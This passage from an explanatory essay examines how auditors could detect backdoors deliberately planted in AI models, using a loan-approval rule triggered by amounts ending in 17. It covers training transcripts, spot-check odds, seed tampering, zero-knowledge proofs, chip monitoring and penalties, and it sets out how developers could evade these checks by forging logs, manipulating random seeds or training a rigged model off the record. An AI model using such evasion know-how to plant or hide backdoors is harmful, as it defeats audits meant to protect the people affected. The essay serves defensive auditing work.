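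*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's provisions on overriding state laws. Dario Amodei wrote on X on 7 December that those provisions had been too broad. In the Chinese translation of his post, published with 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he commits the company to supporting mandatory audits and embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Evaluators with that access would be much harder to deceive than evaluators who see only what a developer submits, but the post does not specify who would choose them.

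Would the fines deter anyone? By the condition used earlier for malware authors and Volkswagen, a developer with a 26 per cent chance of being caught profits from cheating if the gain is more than about 0.35 times the loss. Take a developer with annual revenue of 5 billion, in dollars or euros:

| Rule | Largest fine | Gain above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $350,000 |
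| EU AI Act | €150 million | €53 million |
| FRONTIER Act, if a false report stood for a year and every day counted | $365 million | $128 million |

These figures leave out lost customers, lawsuits and prison sentences, which could matter more than the fine. All three thresholds fall if the developer can test its model against the audit first.

### Weights without records

American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights have white-box access but none of the surrounding material. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a November report that these models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users.

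Downloadable weights have real advantages for an auditor. She can run any test she likes without the developer watching, and the developer can't alter her copy afterwards. Others can look too. If 20 groups each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a planted behaviour, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would find it. (They would probably use many of the same tools, so the real figure would be lower.)

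Finding an odd behaviour doesn't establish whether anyone intended it, as with DeepSeek's insecure code. The training records might settle the question, but a company that downloads a model for free has no contract that lets it demand them. The European Commission could request them under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which applies to any provider the Act covers, or to its representative. A developer that didn't need the European market might refuse, and the copies already downloaded would keep working.

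The House committees compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The comparison supports checking a model before building it into a product, but it doesn't show that anyone has planted a behaviour in any of these models.

### Honest reasons for secrecy

Honest developers also have reasons to keep their models hard to inspect. A competitor who obtained the weights could copy a model that was expensive to train. Attackers who learned how a company's misuse probes work could try to avoid them. The trade group NetChoice has objected that the FRONTIER Act's audits "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

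These are reasons to keep secrets from the public and from rivals, and a law can protect those secrets while still letting the auditor see them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could require licensed auditors to follow security and confidentiality rules, as long as the rules were narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets. The auditors would have to describe in their report any material limit on what they could see. For the separate annual audits of compliance, a developer could make auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. A developer suspected of hiding something shouldn't supply that AI system.

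Proof of ownership is a harder case, because it can involve a real backdoor. To recognise stolen copies, a developer can train a model to give unusual, preset answers to a list of inputs. Suppose the loan firm uses 30 nonsense applications, and an unrelated model has a one-half chance of giving the preset answer to each. An unrelated model would match all 30 by luck only about once in a billion times. The firm has to keep the list secret, since a thief who had it could train the answers away. An auditor who found the backdoor might reasonably take it for fraud.

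A rule could require developers to declare every planted behaviour to the auditor in confidence, and any undeclared one would be a breach, whatever its purpose. A developer that didn't trust the auditor with its list could instead give her a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before the audit. Nobody could feasibly work out the contents from the fingerprint. If she later found a suspicious input, the developer would show her the list, and she could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it.

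Declaring a behaviour wouldn't make it acceptable. The firm could list "amounts ending in 17" as a mark of ownership, so the auditor would still have to judge its effect, and she should reject a mark that gets real applicants loans. Under such a rule, she could prove a breach without finding the trigger or working out everything the behaviour does. She would still need reliable evidence of how the firm trained the model to show that somebody planted the behaviour, because a model can learn a similar pattern from a branch's old fees.

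## Checking how a model was trained

Evidence of how a firm trained its model is weak if the firm could have fabricated it afterwards. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed records that are hard to fake, so that governments could enforce rules on training large models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then built and tested some of the checks on such records. Both papers adapt proof-of-learning, a 2021 proposal for settling who owns a model.

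With such a record, the auditor can check the data, the code and the random numbers used in training without having to understand the finished weights. The rule about 17 may be unreadable in the weights, but it entered the model through at least one of those three.

### The training transcript

The record is called a training transcript. For the loan model, it would work like this:

1. Before training, the firm settles its data, code and settings, and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so it can't swap the files later.
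2. The two sides fix a seed, a short number from which a public algorithm generates all the random numbers that training needs. These determine the starting weights and the order of the examples.
3. During training, the firm regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the weights at that moment, and sends the auditor its fingerprint. Suppose the checkpoints divide the training into 1,000 segments.
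4. After training, the auditor picks some segments at random. She loads the checkpoint from the start of each one, trains on the listed data, and compares her result with the checkpoint at the end.
5. She confirms that the last checkpoint is the model the bank received.

The firm must send all its fingerprints before it learns which segments she will pick. Write Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ for the checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and Ŵᵢ for the auditor's own result. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

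e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

which is the gap between the two results divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the results are 0.1 apart, e is 0.01. The auditor accepts the segment if e is below a threshold.

A developer may not want to show anyone its data, so Shavit suggests doing the reruns on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Shavit would treat a developer's refusal to take part at all as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

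### Spot checks

If the firm falsified one segment out of 1,000 and the auditor reruns 50 at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance she would have to rerun 950, which is nearly the whole training. If the firm falsified f segments, her chance is

P = 1 − C(1000 − f, 50) / C(1000, 50)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This comes to 51 per cent for 14 falsified segments and 96 per cent for 60. Random reruns therefore catch a firm that cheated throughout but usually miss one that cheated once.

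She can do better by looking for anomalies first. One check is how far the weights moved in each segment. Choi and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights in 18 segments and added undeclared text to one of them, and the weights moved noticeably further in that segment. Another check uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. For a training example d, they compute

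m(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. On average, m should peak at the checkpoint right after the segment that contains d. If it doesn't, the firm probably didn't train on the data it listed. Applying this to 1 per cent of the data, along with a check on the order of the examples, would cost about 1.3 per cent as much as the original training. It can't reveal extra data, though, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for.

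Suppose these checks put the falsified segment among the 25 most suspicious ones 60 per cent of the time. If the auditor reruns those 25 and another 25 chosen at random, her chance of finding it rises from 5 to 61 per cent at nearly the same cost. But if the firm made that segment look ordinary enough that the checks never flagged it, only the random reruns could find it, and her chance would fall to 2.6 per cent.

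Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't yet detect an inserted backdoor, which may need very little extra data. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that forged logs can pass the original 2021 spot check and take less work to produce than honest training. The auditor does have the advantage of moving second. Shavit points out that a developer has to commit to its transcript without knowing all the checks, and that nuclear inspectors keep some of their methods secret to gain the same advantage.

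A more detailed training record is harder to forge. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that adds a signed entry for every training step and replays randomly chosen steps. On a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 1.19 times slower. Outsiders can also ask whether a particular example was in the training data. However, the practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, which the developer must not be able to imitate. This is white-box cryptography again, and attackers broke every entry in the 2017 contest. The paper's security proof assumes a stronger and slower method instead.

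### Who chooses the random numbers

A developer can plant the white-box backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. If an auditor reran the training with those same numbers, the result would match the developer's model, so the check would not reveal the backdoor.

They list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the firm can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. The first is the simplest, but it requires the firm to trust the client. A coin-flipping protocol protects both sides. To agree on a number from 0 to 99, for example:

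1. The auditor secretly picks 62. She sends the firm a fingerprint of this number joined to a long random string, so the firm can't find it by trying all hundred possibilities.
2. The firm announces its own number, 80.
3. The auditor reveals 62 and the string, and the firm checks them against the fingerprint.
4. They add the numbers and drop the hundreds, which gives 42.

If either side picks at random, the result is random, whatever the other side does. The auditor should send the fingerprint, because the side that sends it learns the result first and could break off the protocol if it disliked the number. With several servers, one honest server is enough.

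Choi and colleagues make the seed depend on the data as well:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H computes a fingerprint, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is an extra number. Changing one digit in one loan record changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of all the examples, so the firm can't train on one dataset and later present a cleaner one with the same checkpoints. In this scheme the firm chooses r, a 32-bit number, which lets it pick from about 4.3 billion seeds. Setting r by coin flip after the firm has committed to its data would remove that choice.

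This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can list the data in advance.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The firm could give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof instead of showing her its data and checkpoints. This is a cryptographic proof that the firm carried out a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the computation.

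The firm first commits to its data and weights with a special kind of fingerprint, which lets it later prove facts about the contents. It then writes each training step as a huge set of equations. Most of the work in a step is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. A method called the sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a million terms take about 20 rounds. In each round the firm sends a simple polynomial, which the verifier tests at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false claim survives m rounds with probability at most

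m·d / |F|

where |F| is the number of points the verifier can choose from. With 20 rounds, degree 2 and |F| at about 2²⁵⁴, as in current systems, that is around 10⁻⁷⁵. For steps that aren't sums or products, the firm proves that each input and output appears together in a public table.

A verifier can check such a proof in seconds, but producing one is slow:

| What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce it |
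|---|---|---|
| One step of full training | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning on one example | 13 billion weights | 249 seconds, plus 554 to commit to the data and weights |
| A finished model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations, plus the commitment |

The first row describes Kaizen, a system from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The second is from *zkLoRA* (2025), in which Liao, Wang and colleagues trained only a small adapter and left the model's original weights fixed. The third is from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), by Liang, Guo and colleagues, who also collected the figures for Kaizen.

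Proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps at 249 seconds each would take one graphics processor 29 days, not counting the commitments. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving such a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. If the same ratio applied to the cost of a full training run, proving a £10 million run would cost about £10 billion. So in 2026 a firm could afford to prove a short round of fine-tuning, but not the training of a large model from scratch.

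Secrecy is also a drawback for the bank. The proof would show that the firm trained on the data it committed to, but the auditor couldn't search that data for loans ending in 17. Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving the training. They prove only how well the finished model does on texts the auditor chooses after the firm has committed to the weights. This stops the firm from tailoring the model to her test, but it doesn't show how the firm trained it.

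### Honest training on dishonest data

If the firm's data include invented loans that end in 17, honest training on them produces the rigged model, and every rerun matches.

The auditor therefore has to examine the data too. The transcript makes this worthwhile because it ties the model to a complete dataset instead of a sample the firm selected. Loan records are also much easier to read than weights. A table of approval rates for applicants with no income, grouped by the last two digits of the amount, has only 100 rows, and the row for 17 would stand out. A mark that combined several fields would take far more tables to find.

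The bank would be safer if it supplied the data and the training program itself and chose the random numbers jointly with the firm, so that the firm contributed only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues see this as the case where checking the training helps. They consider checking much harder when the firm also supplies expertise, which is probably what the bank hired it for.

If the firm began with a public language model, its transcript covers only the firm's own training, and the weights it started from could already contain a backdoor. The bank would need a transcript for the public model too, and few exist. *OPEN-1B* (2026), released in September, describes its model as the first fully auditable open-source language model.

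### Reruns that don't quite match

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Suppose a processor keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, then adds that to 100, it gets 101. Different processors add in different orders, and the small differences grow over many training steps. If an auditor repeats the training and gets a different result, the firm could blame rounding for a mismatch it caused itself.

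One response is to measure how large honest differences get and reject anything larger. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten graphics processors, using gradients, the numbers used to work out how each training step changes the weights. None of the attacks tried succeeded, including some designed around the limit, and the checks added 14.3 per cent to the computing. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest results failed when the training set-up stayed the same, and at most 1.1 per cent failed when the limit was reused for other set-ups, such as different data or processors. Even a 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate could be too high for an audit with 50 reruns, because 22 per cent of honest firms would fail at least one if the false alarms were independent. The auditor should therefore repeat a failed rerun before accusing anyone.

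The other response is to make the reruns exact. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) calculated with extra digits and recorded how the trainer rounded, so that the auditor could round the same way. This gave identical results on three types of processor, for models of up to 117 million weights. By November 2026, *ReplayAudit* (2026) had exactly reproduced all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the models' accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training.

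If training can be reproduced exactly, a firm can't blame rounding for a discrepancy and has to explain even a single different bit in a rerun segment. But making training exactly reproducible can slow it down. In the OPEN-1B run, the main matrix operations were several times slower than with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, its developers trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model had used, and it did worse on standard tests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which applies the idea of reproducible builds to AI, calls exact reproduction of large models a "tractable engineering problem", and the progress since 2024 supports that.

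### Training off the record

The firm could keep a perfect transcript of a clean model's training and secretly train a rigged model too. If the bank runs the model on its own computers, it can compare the weights with the last fingerprint in the transcript. If the model stays on the firm's servers, the bank can't tell which model it is using.

Shavit's reply is to monitor the chips. Each one would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explains every fingerprint. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and an international register would list who owns each chip, so that nobody could build up a secret stock. If a secret run uses a share c of a developer's chips for t days, and each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average, the number of chips to inspect for a probability P of catching the run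 is about

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − c(1 − e^(−ft)))

If a developer with 10,000 chips secretly used 100 of them for 30 days, inspectors would need to examine 242 chips for a 90 per cent chance of catching it, assuming one fingerprint every ten days.

Training a model to follow the loan firm's rule might take only one chip for one day. The same 242 inspections would then have about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a trace. Shavit says the scheme doesn't cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models. It also needs chips that log reliably, and in June 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that such logging was one to five years away.

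### Protection that doesn't depend on finding the rule

The bank can also reduce the harm from a rule it never finds. Filtering the model's inputs is more dependable than further training, which some backdoors survive. If the bank rounds every amount to the nearest hundred, the model never receives an amount ending in 17.

Strict filtering can eliminate the problem. Suppose the bank sorts incomes into 20 bands, amounts into 20, job types into five and years at the address into five, and gives the model nothing else. Only 10,000 different applications are then possible, so the bank can try every one before it signs the contract and see which are approved. As long as the model always gives the same answer to the same input, no hidden rule can produce a decision the bank hasn't already seen. The model would lose some accuracy, and this method can't be used for a system that has to read free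 text.

Limiting the model's authority also makes the firm's secret worth less. If the model may lend at most £5,000 to someone with no income, a customer who wanted £20,017 gets about a quarter of that.

### Whistleblowers

An employee of the firm may know about the rule even if no tool can find it. With a tip from that employee, the bank could skip the very hard search and check for the rule by just submitting a few applications ending in 17.

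Suppose everyone who knows the secret has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. With ten such people, the chance that at least one reports it within five years is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

With two people, the chance is 40 per cent. Legal protection from dismissal, an anonymous way to report and a reward could all raise the yearly figure. If they doubled it to 10 per cent, the chance with two people would rise to 65 per cent. People who share a secret often share an interest in keeping it, so the true figures may be lower. A programmer who planted the rule alone has no accomplice to give him away, but colleagues might notice if he had to falsify a transcript. Requiring transcripts also helps whistleblowing, because forging one may require help from the people who manage the data, the training and the storage.

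### When a small chance of discovery is enough

Suppose the firm would gain £1 million by cheating and the auditor's random spot checks are the only danger, so that p, the chance of getting caught, is 5 per cent. By the condition used for malware authors and Volkswagen, cheating stops paying once the loss L satisfies

L > 0.95 × £1 million / 0.05 = £19 million

A penalty of £20 million would deter the firm, even though 19 times out of 20 nobody would find the rule.

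This fails if the firm can't pay the fine. If it has only £5 million to lose, cheating earns it £700,000 on average, however large the fine. Su and colleagues would therefore have the provider pay a deposit before it starts and forfeit the money if it fails an audit. They note that honest providers can fail too, because of rounding. If 2.5 per cent of them did, the deposit in this example would have to double from £19 million to £38 million, which no small firm could raise for a £1 million gain.

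Raising the chance of discovery works better. If two employees know the secret and there is a 40 per cent chance that one of them reports it, p rises from 5 to 43 per cent, and a loss of about £1.3 million is enough to deter cheating. The firm with £5 million would then do better to stay honest. Prison sentences also help, because a manager can't avoid them by letting the company go bankrupt.

No penalty deters a developer that is sure it won't be caught, as Volkswagen's managers may have been. A fine would also do little to deter a developer that plants a behaviour on its own government's orders, since that government is unlikely to enforce the fine.
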